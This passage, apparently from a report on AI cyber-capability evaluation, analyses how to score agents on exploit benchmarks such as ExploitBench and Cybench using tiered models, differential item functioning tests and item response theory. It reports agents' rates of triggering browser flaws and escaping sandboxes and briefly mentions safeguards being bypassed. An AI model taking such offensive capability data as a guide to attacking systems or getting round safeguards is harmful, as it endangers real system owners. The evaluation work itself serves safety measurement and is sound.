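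ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley, 2026), the set of 41 browser-engine flaws, nearly fits the sequential model. It awards credit for 16 capabilities arranged in five tiers, from reaching the flawed code to taking control of the program. The tiers are ordered, but the capabilities within each tier are not, so the results fit a chain of five steps better than a chain of 16.

Lee and Brumley also report how often an agent that has reached one capability reaches the next, which is what the sequential model describes. The table gives these rates for whole tiers, calculated from their counts of flaws on the assumption that an agent credited with one tier had also passed the earlier ones.

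| Tier | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the flawed code | 41 of 41 | 41 of 41 | 40 of 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 of 41 (90%) | 27 of 41 (66%) | 23 of 40 (58%) |
| Gains limited control inside the engine's sandbox | 35 of 37 (95%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| Gains control outside the sandbox | 21 of 35 (60%) | 2 of 13 (15%) | 0 of 16 |
| Takes control of the program | 18 of 21 (86%) | 1 of 2 | Not reached |

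Escaping the sandbox, the barrier meant to contain an attack, was the hardest step for all three models. Lee and Brumley put Mythos Preview's success rate at this step at about 100%, but they included only the 21 flaws where it had escaped. It reached the sandbox tier on 35 flaws, so its success rate across all of them was 60%.

The usual score, the share of the 16 capabilities reached, doesn't show this pattern. It also gives the tiers unequal weight. The tier outside the sandbox has five capabilities and can add as much as 31 percentage points, while the last tier, taking control of the program, has two and can add at most 12.5.

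Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rank in opposite orders on the third and fourth tiers, but the numbers are too small to suggest two skills. Their order on the third tier also depended on the setup. When Lee and Brumley's program prompted the agents to keep going and test their work, GPT-5.5 reached that tier on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini reached it on 8 instead of 16, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical errors.

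Two features of the scoring complicate a sequential analysis. The counts combine three runs on each flaw, so the evaluator would need the results of the separate runs. Agents could also submit their work as often as they liked and learn which capabilities they had achieved. According to McFadyen and colleagues, agents on AISI's ranges learned only whether they had completed the whole task. An ability estimated from ExploitBench therefore includes the benefit of more detailed feedback. Few runs were stopped by the limit of 300 turns, though, so most of the failures were probably real failures rather than runs cut short.

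The case for partial credit is strongest when no agent can finish a task. In preliminary tests by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, no agent completed any of the ten challenges, so pass-or-fail scoring would have given them all zero. The researchers used published solutions to divide each challenge into checkpoints along a single path and added up the checkpoints each agent passed. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 35%, the next best model 22% and the weakest 5%.

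These linear checkpoints suit the sequential model, provided that the labels are right. An AI system read the records and decided which checkpoints each agent had passed. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, it scored 0.72 with human judges, and the humans scored 0.78 with each other. If the system misses an early checkpoint that an agent passed, the labels will show the agent passing a later step without the earlier one, which is impossible under the sequential model. An agent that finds a different route to the goal will produce the same pattern, so each route needs its own list of checkpoints.

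The limit of 60 actions per run causes more doubt. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 57 on average, and several other models used almost all 60, so the limit must have ended many runs. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 actions and then tended to get lost, which suggests a higher limit would have helped only a little.

Evaluators could find out why agents stall by starting some runs partway along the chain and supplying everything the earlier steps would have produced. If GLM-5.2 could complete the step where it stalls on The Last Ones when started there, its difficulty would be sustaining a long attack; if it still failed, the step itself would be too hard for it. Such runs would also provide evidence about the late steps that few agents reach on their own.

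## Tasks that favour some agents at equal ability

A task shows differential item functioning (DIF) when equally able agents from two groups have different chances of solving it, for example because one group saw the solution during training. The stability argument relies on tasks not showing DIF. If many do, an agent's estimated ability depends partly on how many tasks in the suite favour its family (the models descended from one developer's work).

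Exam boards routinely check for DIF, but AI evaluators rarely do. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) noted that little research on language models had addressed the problem. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review from a few months later, called DIF analysis across model families "still nascent".

### A gap in success rates is not enough

Suppose families R and F have 40 agents each. In both families, weak agents solve a certain task 20% of the time and strong agents 60% of the time. If 30 of R's agents are weak but only 10 of F's are, R will solve the task 12 times in 40 and F 20 times in 40. The task favours neither family at equal ability, and F leads only because it has more strong agents. Psychometricians call this kind of gap impact. The tutorial *Checking Equity* shows with real test data that two groups can differ clearly in total score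 even when no question on the test is biased.

The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* treats DIF as necessary but not sufficient for bias. If F's agents do better on a website task than R's agents of the same overall ability, the solution may have leaked into F's training data, or F's agents may really be better at attacking websites.

### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The usual check compares agents within bands of similar ability. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the method in 1959 for studies of disease, and Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied it to exam questions. Here are results for one capture-the-flag task, with 20 agents of each family in each band:

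| Ability band | R solves | R fails | F solves | F fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| High | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

In the low band, R's odds of success are 4 to 16, or 0.25, and F's are 1. In the high band they are 1.5 and 4. The test combines the two bands into a common odds ratio, α, where n is the number of agents in a band:

α = [sum of (R solves × F fails / n)] / [sum of (F solves × R fails / n)]

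With these numbers, α is (1 + 1.2) / (4 + 3.2), or 0.31. At equal ability, R's odds of solving the task are less than a third of F's, which makes the task about 1.2 logits harder for R.

Testing companies convert the odds ratio to a delta value:

delta = −2.35 × ln(α)

Here delta is 2.8, and the positive sign means that the task favours F. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) gives the industry's rule for interpreting delta. DIF is negligible (class A) if delta's absolute value is below 1 or if chance could explain delta. DIF is large (class C) if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly above 1. Everything in between is class B.

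A delta of 2.8 is almost twice the minimum size for class C. Maeda and Lu compared boys with girls on about 42,000 school test questions, and only about 1% of the questions reached 1.5. But the standard error in the example is about 1.2, so the true value could plausibly be 1 or less, and the task falls in class B under the rule. Eighty agents are too few to tell whether the true value is above 1. According to Maeda and Lu, the analysis needs at least hundreds of test-takers in each group, and few cyber benchmarks have results for more than a few dozen agents in total.

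Testing each task at the usual 5% significance level also produces false alarms, flagging about two tasks in a suite of 40 even when all are fair. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* notes that if about 5% of the questions on a real exam are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be errors.

### Logistic regression and fitted difficulties

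The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss a task that favours weak agents of one family and strong agents of the other. Suppose R solves 4 of 20 in the low band and 16 of 20 in the high band, while F solves 10 of 20 in both. The common odds ratio is 1 and delta is 0, even though the families' solve rates differ in both bands.

Logistic regression can detect this pattern. The evaluator fits the equation

log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × group + β₃ × score × group

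where score is the number of other tasks the agent solved, and group is 0 for R and 1 for F. If β₂ differs from zero while β₃ is zero, the task favours one family by the same number of logits at every level of ability. If β₃ differs from zero, the advantage grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises. The evaluator fits the equation with and without the last two terms and checks whether they improve the fit by more than chance would.

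The evaluator can also use a Rasch model to estimate the task's difficulty separately from each family's results, then put both estimates on one scale and compare them. If the difficulty is 0.9 for R and −0.3 for F, each with a standard error of 0.35, the gap is 1.2 logits with a standard error of 0.5, close to the result of the worked example. Schulz (1990), in *DIF detection*, argued that this comparison is more sensitive than the Mantel-Haenszel test and at least as reliable. The Rasch comparison also suits cyber data better because it doesn't match agents on raw scores, which mean little when agents have attempted different tasks.

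### Why the anchors need purifying

Each of these tests needs a fair measure of ability. If the measure includes tasks that favour F, then F's agents look more able than they are. The test then compares them with R agents that have the same measured ability but are actually more able, so fair tasks look biased against F.

Suppose 10 of 40 tasks are a full logit easier for F and the other 30 are fair. If the evaluator aligns the two families' scales using the average difficulty of all 40 tasks, the 10 will seem only 0.75 logits easier for F, and the fair ones will seem 0.25 logits harder. If 20 tasks favour F by a full logit, those 20 will seem 0.5 logits easier for F and the other 20 will seem 0.5 logits harder, and the results will not show which half is fair. Luppescu, in *Real and Artifical DIF Detection Examined*, concludes more generally that which questions show the largest apparent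 DIF depends on the reference point.

Purification is the standard remedy. The evaluator tests every task, removes the flagged ones from the ability measure, recalculates the agents' abilities from the remaining tasks, called anchors, and repeats the process until the set of anchors stops changing. This usually helps. Simulations in *DIF detection with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure* (Socha, DeMars and colleagues, 2015) supported combining purification with narrow ability bands whenever feasible, but those in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures* (Zwick, Ye and Isham, 2013) showed that purification doesn't always make the results more accurate. It works best when most tasks are fair to begin with.

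The same check can flag faulty anchor tasks, which link one year's cyber results to the next. *An Illustration of a Mantel-Haenszel Procedure to Flag Misbehaving Common Items* (Michaelides, 2008) used it to find shared exam questions that were easier or harder for one cohort than for the next at equal ability. The check can catch a single leaked anchor, but not a leak that affects all the anchors equally.

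### Twenty runs are not twenty agents

Evaluators with too few agents may be tempted to run each model many times and count every run as a test-taker. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues) did this with six chatbots, each of which took a 22-question chemistry test and a 40-question university entrance exam 20 times. It compared the 120 runs with the answers of 931 school students and more than 4,800 exam candidates.

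The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 46 of the 62 questions, and logistic regression flagged 20. To see how many flags might be false, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of people 50 times. Logistic regression then flagged nothing on the entrance exam, and on the chemistry test it repeatedly flagged only a few questions, which were poor measures of ability. The Mantel-Haenszel test produced many more false flags, so Zeinfeld and colleagues recommend logistic regression.

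They also report that the two tests often differed on which group a question favoured. In fact, the two lists give opposite directions for all 20 questions that both tests flagged, which looks more like a reversed sign in one list than a real disagreement. The raw results fit the logistic regression. For instance, question 6 favours students in the regression, and 92% of students answered it correctly, against 48% of chatbot runs.

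The check with random samples has a gap, though. Those samples consisted of separate people, whereas the chatbot group consisted of six models answering the same questions again and again. If m runs of each model have a correlation of ρ with one another, the effective number of test-takers is roughly

total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 20 runs per chatbot and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same chatbot, the 120 runs give about as much information as 11 independent test-takers. The false-alarm rate could therefore be much higher for real chatbots than for random people.

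The same correction changes the result of the worked example. If each group of 20 agents were really five models run four times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same model, the standard error of delta would rise from 1.2 to 1.9. A delta of 2.8 would then be within the range expected by chance, and the task would drop to class A.

### Near-ties that depend on the questions

Outside cybersecurity, researchers have enough models to measure how much DIF matters to a ranking. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) compared the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families of open models. They used five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and common sense, each answered by 1,823 to 5,000 models. Most of the models are variants that individuals and companies have built and uploaded.

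Zheng and Yang divided the uploaders into two halves. Using the models from one half, they estimated how much each question favoured some model families over others at equal ability, allowing for many separate abilities, and purified the estimates three times. Within each subject and level of difficulty, they kept the 50% of questions with the smallest family differences. They used these questions to rank the models in the other half, then swapped the halves, so that no uploader's models helped choose the questions used to rank them. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random subsets of questions of the same size and with the same mix of subjects and difficulties.

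The overall rankings barely moved. The rankings on all questions and on low-DIF questions had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.95, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. Pairs within one percentage point of each other were far less stable:

| Benchmark | Near-ties reversed on low-DIF questions | Near-ties reversed on random subsets | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
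| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

On MMLU-Pro, a lead of up to one point was almost useless for predicting which model would lead on the low-DIF questions. On WinoGrande, the shortest benchmark, choosing questions at random already reversed the order of so many nearly tied models that removing the high-DIF questions made no further difference.

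Families explain only part of the effect. On the other four benchmarks, near-ties between two models of the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than on random subsets. For pairs from different families, the excess was 7 to 18 points larger. The size of the effect is less well established than its existence, because it depends on how the abilities are estimated. With a second method, the total excess for pairs from different families fell from 24 points to 9 on MMLU and from 17 to 7.5 on BIG-Bench Hard.

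No model family had a consistent advantage across benchmarks. On the low-DIF questions, the same Gemma models gained an average of 2.0 points on MMLU and lost an average of 0.5 on HellaSwag. Zheng and Yang also could not say what makes a question favour a family. Two AI models labelled the content of 250 high-DIF questions and 250 matched ones, but no type of content stood out. The family differences can't be pure noise, though, because they were partly the same in both halves of the uploaders.

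The one-point band is almost too narrow to apply to cyber benchmarks, because one Cybench task is worth 2.5 points. But in the four affected benchmarks, even pairs up to five points apart (two Cybench tasks) reversed 5 to 19 points more often than on random subsets. When two agents from different developers are only one or two tasks apart, their order probably depends on which tasks are in the suite.

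### The same question in another language

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, November 2026) measured DIF between language versions of a test, rather than between families of models. About 100 language models answered the same mathematics problems in 11 languages and the same general-knowledge questions in seven. The study tested whether translation made a question harder or easier by more than the change of language did for the test as a whole.

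Dhar and colleagues took as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages, and compared the rest with their English versions. On average, 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the knowledge questions showed significant DIF, with mean shifts of 1.14 and 1.50 logits. The chance of answering a flagged question correctly typically moved by about 38 percentage points. Swahili had the highest rate of DIF on the knowledge questions, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on the mathematics problems, at 63%.

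Some of these shifts may come from poor translations, and all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might be less affected. Still, arithmetic problems often changed in difficulty when translated, even though their solutions are the same in every language. Cyber evaluators make comparable changes when they convert a contest puzzle to the format a scaffold expects or rewrite its description, so they can't assume that its difficulty stays the same.

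### Leaked solutions, refusals and awkward tools

A limited search of preprints turned up no DIF study of cyber tasks. Researchers have documented several possible causes of DIF in these tasks, but not the size of the resulting bias.

Published solutions, which Ji and colleagues collected by the thousand, are the most obvious source of differential item functioning (DIF). If every developer trains on the same solutions, the tasks become easier for all new models and no model family gains an advantage. DIF would appear between models trained before and after a solution came out, or between models whose developers filter out such material and models whose developers don't. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on the version of ExploitBench rebuilt from recent flaws. Leakage would produce this drop, but the recent flaws may simply be harder. An evaluator could test this by giving both versions to an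 older model whose training predates all the flaws. If that model does equally well on both, leakage is the better explanation.

Safety refusals, like those Meta's testers saw on Cybench, count as failures in a raw success rate. Suppose an agent solves a task 60% of the time when it doesn't refuse, but refuses on half of its attempts. Its success rate falls to 30%, which makes the task look 1.25 logits harder for that agent. This bias is about as large as the one in the worked example.

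Refusals can also depend on how a user words a request. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analysed 168 chat logs from a contest where people could consult Anthropic's Claude models. The models' safety rules blocked a request 19 times, and 91% of these cases came from people new to AI. One of them asked outright for a target's social security number. Since all the models came from one developer, the logs can't show whether model families refuse different tasks, which would produce DIF between them.

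The best evidence is about how well the scaffold fits the task. The same study also tested AI agents on the contest's 17 challenges. The table shows how many of these Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved with each of four scaffolds.

| Scaffold | Cryptography (3) | Reverse engineering (3) | Forensics (4) | Web (2) | Other (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own agent | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
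| NYU's CTF agent | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cybench's agent | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

NYU's agent matched the best scaffolds on cryptography but solved neither web challenge, because its network tool couldn't hold an interactive session. A single penalty for a weak scaffold would not describe this well, since the scaffold's effect depends on the kind of task. With two to five challenges in each category, the pattern in the scores alone could be luck, but the logs make it more credible because they show the tool failing.

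If each developer's model runs in its own scaffold, a task that needs an interactive session will appear to favour one family of models when the advantage comes from the tools in that family's scaffold.

### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for agents

Human-time calibration treats a task's difficulty for people as a guide to its difficulty for agents. This works only if DIF between people and agents is small or averages out. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* has the most direct data, since human teams and 12 combinations of model and scaffold faced the same 17 challenges. Six of them illustrate the range:

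| Challenge | Human teams that solved it | AI agents that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| First forensics challenge | 86% | 100% |
| First cryptography challenge | 63% | 33% |
| Second cryptography challenge | 51% | 75% |
| A logic challenge | 44% | 92% |
| Second reverse-engineering challenge | 35% | 25% |
| Second web challenge | 5% | 33% |

The first cryptography challenge was easier than the logic challenge for people but much harder for agents. A difference in overall ability can't explain this reversal, because under the Rasch model the easier of two tasks is easier for every group, however able. Chance might explain some of it, because the 12 agents were built from three models and four scaffolds, so they were far from independent.

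The order of difficulty is quite similar for people and agents, although, as the study concludes, individual challenges that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for agents. Human and agent success rates have a rank correlation of about 0.87 across all 17 challenges, and about 0.67 without the five that no agent solved. The human teams could consult AI models during the contest, so their results were probably closer to the agents' than unaided people's would have been.

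Some of the mismatches have mundane causes. One reverse-engineering challenge involved a program with a graphical window, but the agent's sandbox had no display, and the agent used up its budget trying to make the program run. It solved the challenge after a person steered it towards reading the code and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in agents tested alongside ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The agents had an advantage in searching systematically and working on several targets at once, but struggled with graphical interfaces.

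Research on school tests suggests that the difficulty of questions for AI matches their difficulty for humans more closely in some areas than in others. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews studies in which language models preserved much of the human order of difficulty, though how much varied widely between subjects and tests. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) tried 18 models as stand-ins for human test-takers and found none reliable enough. In the chemistry test, experts judged that chatbots were better than equally able students at avoiding common misconceptions, but worse at reading partial diagrams and at long calculations.

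A question may not even measure the same thing in a language model as in a person. *Position* (2025) gives an example from personality testing in which open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers to one question, but about 6% of the variation in a language model's answers.

DIF of this kind can distort a time horizon. If an agent's odds of success fall by about 60% each time the human working time doubles, a task that is 1.2 logits harder for agents than for people is as hard for that agent as one that takes people about 2.4 times as long. If the long tasks in a suite are mostly of a kind that suits agents, the estimated horizon will be too long, and evaluators cannot detect this from the human timings. They can check by estimating the horizon separately for each kind of task, if there are enough tasks of each kind.

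### Should evaluators remove the flagged tasks?

The main objection to DIF analysis is that a flagged task may reflect a real skill. If family F's agents are better than R's at attacking websites, every website task will favour F at equal overall ability. Removing those tasks would hide a difference that a defender of websites needs to know about. It would also narrow the test to whatever all the families do equally well.

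Evidence from school testing supports the objection. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the text of the questions and looked at which words drove the predictions. Many of the words belonged to small topics that the test designers had included on purpose. They suggest that this may be why expert reviews of flagged questions so often end inconclusively.

One reply is to fit a multidimensional model, which separates the skills, and look for DIF in what remains. Zheng and Yang allowed for as many as 128 abilities and still found differences between families, though they accept that some of these may reflect real differences in skill. They say their findings don't justify removing questions. No cyber suite has enough tasks or agents for such an analysis.

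A more practical reply is that a flagged task should be investigated before drawing conclusions. Sometimes the task is broken. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) found inconsistent materials in 338 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, or 22.4%. In one run by the model GLM-5.3, it also classified 89 of 1,286 successes as triggering the wrong flaw, and could not confirm another 10. Without these 99, the model's score falls from 85.3% to 78.8%. If one family's agents trigger wrong flaws more often than another's, these tasks will favour that family for a reason unrelated to the skill they are meant to test.

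When the task is sound, the evaluator can ask whether the advantage would carry over to a real attack. Skill with websites would, but a memorised solution would not help against a new target, and an awkward network tool would hinder only attackers who kept that scaffold. Refusals are harder to classify because they protect against ordinary users but perhaps not against someone who can bypass the safeguards, so it makes sense to report results with and without refusals.

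This approach is easier to apply to groups of tasks than to single ones. With ten independent agents in each family, all solving a task about half the time, the estimated gap in the task's difficulty between the families has a standard error of about 0.9 logits. For the average of 20 such tasks, the standard error is about 0.2. An evaluator could use this to test whether tasks with published solutions, or tasks that need a graphical interface, favour one family as a group. The evaluator has to choose the groups before anyone looks at the results, because tasks picked for seeming to favour a family will always appear to favour it as a group.

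## Whether the estimates are more stable than raw success rates

Leaked solutions, awkward tools and mixed skills can make a ranking of agents depend on which tasks are in the suite. Ability estimates are worth the extra work if these problems affect them less than they affect success rates. An evaluator can test this by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the agents stay in the same order and roughly the same distance apart.

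### Three tests of stability

One test of stability is to split a suite of tasks at random, rank the agents on each half and compare the two rankings. If every agent attempted every task equally often, the Rasch model's rankings can't be more stable than those from success rates, because both methods rank the agents in the same order within each half. The model's rankings can be more stable when agents attempted different tasks.

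Another test is to add agents to the sample. An agent that solved 24 of 40 tasks has a success rate of 60% regardless of which other agents are tested, so ability estimates cannot be more stable than success rates on this test. Under the two-parameter model, adding agents can even change how the existing agents rank, because the model ranks them by the total discrimination of the tasks they solved. Suppose one agent solves three tasks with a discrimination of 0.5 and another solves two tasks with a discrimination of 2, for totals of 1.5 and 4. If results from new agents lower the discrimination of those two tasks to 0.7, the second agent's total falls to 1.4 and it ranks below the first, although neither agent was run again.

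The last test is to update the suite by retiring tasks that have leaked or become too easy and adding harder ones. Every agent's success rate drops, so last year's results can't be compared with this year's. An ability estimate should stay stable if the difficulties of the old and new tasks are on the same scale.

Psychometric methods are therefore most useful when suites change or agents attempt different tasks. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulated such a case with eight security products and six kinds of attack, from port scans to intrusions by states. Results were missing for a third of the product-attack combinations. A mediocre product faced only easy attacks, while the best product faced mostly hard ones. Ranking the products by average success gave a correlation of 0.81 with their true order, whereas the two-parameter model recovered the order perfectly. When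 no results were missing, both methods recovered it perfectly.

Kang simulated 500 attempts at each combination, using the same formula that the software then fitted. 500 attempts are enough to estimate a product's log-odds of success to within about 0.1 logits, whereas the four attempts per task in *CWE-bench* leave an error of about one logit. The simulation shows that the algebra works with ample data, but it does not show that real agents follow the formula.

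### A steady number can measure the wrong thing

A ranking of models by release date would pass all three tests, but it couldn't be used to compare the hacking ability of two models released on the same day. A strong prior can also make estimates stable but uninformative. If it pulls every agent's estimate close to the average, the estimates will hardly change whatever the agents do.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains that people who use a score to deploy a system or certify it as safe treat the score as evidence of a hidden property, not just as a count of correct answers. For a cyber suite, that property is what an agent could do to real systems. Evidence about that ability has to come from outside the suite, for instance from checking whether the estimates predict success against targets with no planted flaws.

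### How software finds the estimates

The most direct method, joint maximum likelihood, finds the abilities and difficulties that together make the results most probable. It exaggerates the differences between agents. Suppose two agents attempt a long suite of tasks. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't help determine which agent is better. On a task that only one of them solves, the best-fitting difficulty is exactly halfway between their abilities, so the fitted distance from agent to task is half the distance between the agents. If the better agent solves three quarters of these tasks, the true gap is 1.1 logits (the logarithm of 3), but the estimate will be 2.2.

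Adding tasks doesn't reduce the exaggeration, because each task adds another difficulty to estimate. Statisticians call this the incidental parameters problem, and *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) gives it as a reason to avoid joint maximum likelihood. With twelve agents, the exaggeration is only about 9%, and it doesn't change their order.

Marginal maximum likelihood avoids the problem by assuming that abilities follow a known distribution, usually a bell curve. For each agent, it averages over all the abilities the agent might have, which leaves only the task parameters to estimate. The software calculates the abilities afterwards. The method's weakness is that abilities may not follow a bell curve, as in a cyber sample with three frontier models and a cluster of much weaker ones.

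Markov chain Monte Carlo samples possible combinations of abilities and difficulties, more often drawing those that fit the results and the priors well. The spread of the sampled values shows how uncertain each estimate is. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) warns that the computation this needs grows at least in proportion to the number of unknown quantities, which makes the method impractical with millions of results.

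Variational inference is a shortcut that approximates the correct distribution with the closest match from a simpler family. *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021) proposes it because the most accurate existing methods are too slow and the faster ones capture uncertainty poorly. Some researchers now train a neural network to estimate abilities and task parameters instead, though *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) notes that these estimates have lacked error bars.

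Computing speed hardly matters in cyber evaluation. A Rasch model for twelve agents and forty tasks has only 52 unknowns, so an evaluator can easily fit it with Monte Carlo methods. Evaluators are limited more by having too few agents.

### Calibrating with a dozen agents

If twelve agents each have a 10% chance of solving a hard task and each tries it once, there is a 28% chance that they all fail. The best-fitting difficulty is then infinite, as is the best-fitting ability of an agent that solves every task, so any finite estimate depends largely on the prior. Suppose all twelve agents have an ability of 0 and the prior for difficulty is a normal distribution centred on 0. A standard deviation of 1.5 gives a difficulty of about 2.4, while a standard deviation of 3 gives about 3.4, which changes an agent's estimated odds of solving the task almost threefold.

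Discrimination estimates can also grow without limit. If the six strongest agents solve a task and the six weakest fail it, a steeper curve always fits better. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes this problem and shows that it matters even with 192 models. The researchers split the models into random halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each, and took the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of their discrimination on one set of harmful requests and 38% on another. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%. An evaluator who picks the tasks with the highest estimated discrimination in a small sample is therefore picking them partly by chance.

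With fewer language models, the two-parameter fit may fail altogether. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) fitted both the Rasch and two-parameter models to the results of 15 language models. The Rasch model kept the original ranking exactly. The two-parameter fit did not converge, even with a constraint on discrimination, and its ability estimates ranged from about −16 to 11. The study cites a conventional minimum of 200 test-takers for stable two-parameter estimates.

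Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined the problem on a much larger scale. They took task parameters and spreads of ability from six widely used benchmarks and simulated response matrices under three item response models. They compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions: marginal maximum likelihood, Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network. The classical methods could not always handle large benchmarks. The faster methods could, but their rankings and task parameters became unreliable when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve.

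Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test-takers too few to recover task parameters well. They advise evaluators to check their own case by simulation. The evaluator fits the model, treats the estimates as true, generates artificial results for the same number of agents and tasks, and fits the model again. If the second set of estimates is far from the first, the sample is too small. This check takes little compute, but it assumes the model's formula is correct, so it can't reveal that agents have two skills or that a solution has leaked.

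In the simulations in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), the Rasch model needed at least 64 test-takers to recover the parameters almost perfectly from single pass-or-fail results. More complex statistical models need more test-takers. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* found that a method with up to 15 separate abilities fitted badly on every dataset, even with 395 language models.

Cyber studies fall well short of these numbers. *CWE-bench* has 11 agents, the calibration of *SecProbe* used 12, and the Lyptus study covered 15 models. But evaluators don't usually need almost perfect recovery. In Bulut's simulated leaderboards of about 27 or 54 agents, the Rasch-type difficulty estimates had an average correlation of 0.96 with the true difficulties. Sun and colleagues also got stable difficulty estimates from only 12 models with repeated attempts.

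Errors in individual task difficulties also partly cancel when the difficulties are averaged. If twelve agents each try a task once with a 50% chance of solving it, the standard error of its difficulty is about 0.58 logits. For the average difficulty of 40 such tasks, it is about 0.09. A dozen agents can therefore be enough to compare whole suites with a Rasch model, but they are too few to choose tasks well by discrimination.

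### More attempts are not more agents

Repeated attempts seem to be an easy way to reduce the number of agents the Rasch model needs. In simulations, *Item Response Scaling Laws* found that the model needed only two test-takers instead of 64 when each pass or fail was replaced with the underlying chance of success. An evaluator can approximate that chance by running each agent many times on each task.

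The result depends on the agents following the formula exactly, and repeated runs don't add independent test-takers. If one of two agents has memorised a task's solution, fifty attempts will measure its success rate precisely but give a misleading estimate of the task's difficulty for other agents. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) found in simulations that the error in the task parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error from 12 models would take 48.

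Near-copies among the agents can also make the estimates look more stable than they are. A sample of twelve agents might contain one model in four scaffolds, or several versions of another developer's model. If their similarities make a task easy for all of them, the software counts each success as separate evidence that the task is easy, and the standard errors come out too small. Leaving out one agent at a time won't reveal this, because the other copies stay in. Leaving out a whole family of related agents at a time is better, although with only three or four families this may remove a large part of the data.

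### The margin over random questions

The best evidence for psychometric methods comes from larger collections of short questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers 192 models and eight benchmarks, whose 5,255 questions test whether models refuse harmful requests, refuse harmless ones and answer truthfully. The researchers repeatedly calibrated the questions on three quarters of the models and tested the remaining quarter. For each set size, they also drew 100 random sets of questions with the same mix of benchmarks.

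Three fixed tests of 25 questions gave these results:

| Ability | Typical error, chosen questions | Typical error, random questions | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The chosen questions were always better, but for contextual harm the difference was tiny.

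Adaptive testing chooses each model's next question based on its results so far, as *SecProbe* did with repair tasks. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptive questions predicted the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. The study describes this as a saving of 97–99%, but most of that saving comes from asking fewer questions, which random selection also does. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score over all eight, 25 adaptive questions predicted about as well as 55 random ones.

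Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, report similar savings on six safety benchmarks, each with 29 to 82 models. On the full question sets, ranking models by estimated ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by plain score, with correlations of 0.97 to 1.00.

They also argue that ability separates models whose scores bunch near 100%. On one set of 1,000 hostile conversations, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.2 to 6.1. This is less of an advantage than it looks, because the ability scale stretches differences already present in the raw scores without adding evidence. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9%, for example, correspond to 43 failures and one failure. If the model with one failure had failed twice more, its log-odds of success would have dropped by about 1.1 logits.

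Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, separated the effect of converting scores to abilities from the effect of choosing questions. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during training. A model in training should improve fairly smoothly, so rises and falls between neighbouring points are mostly noise. They also checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same skill. Lower numbers are better in every column.

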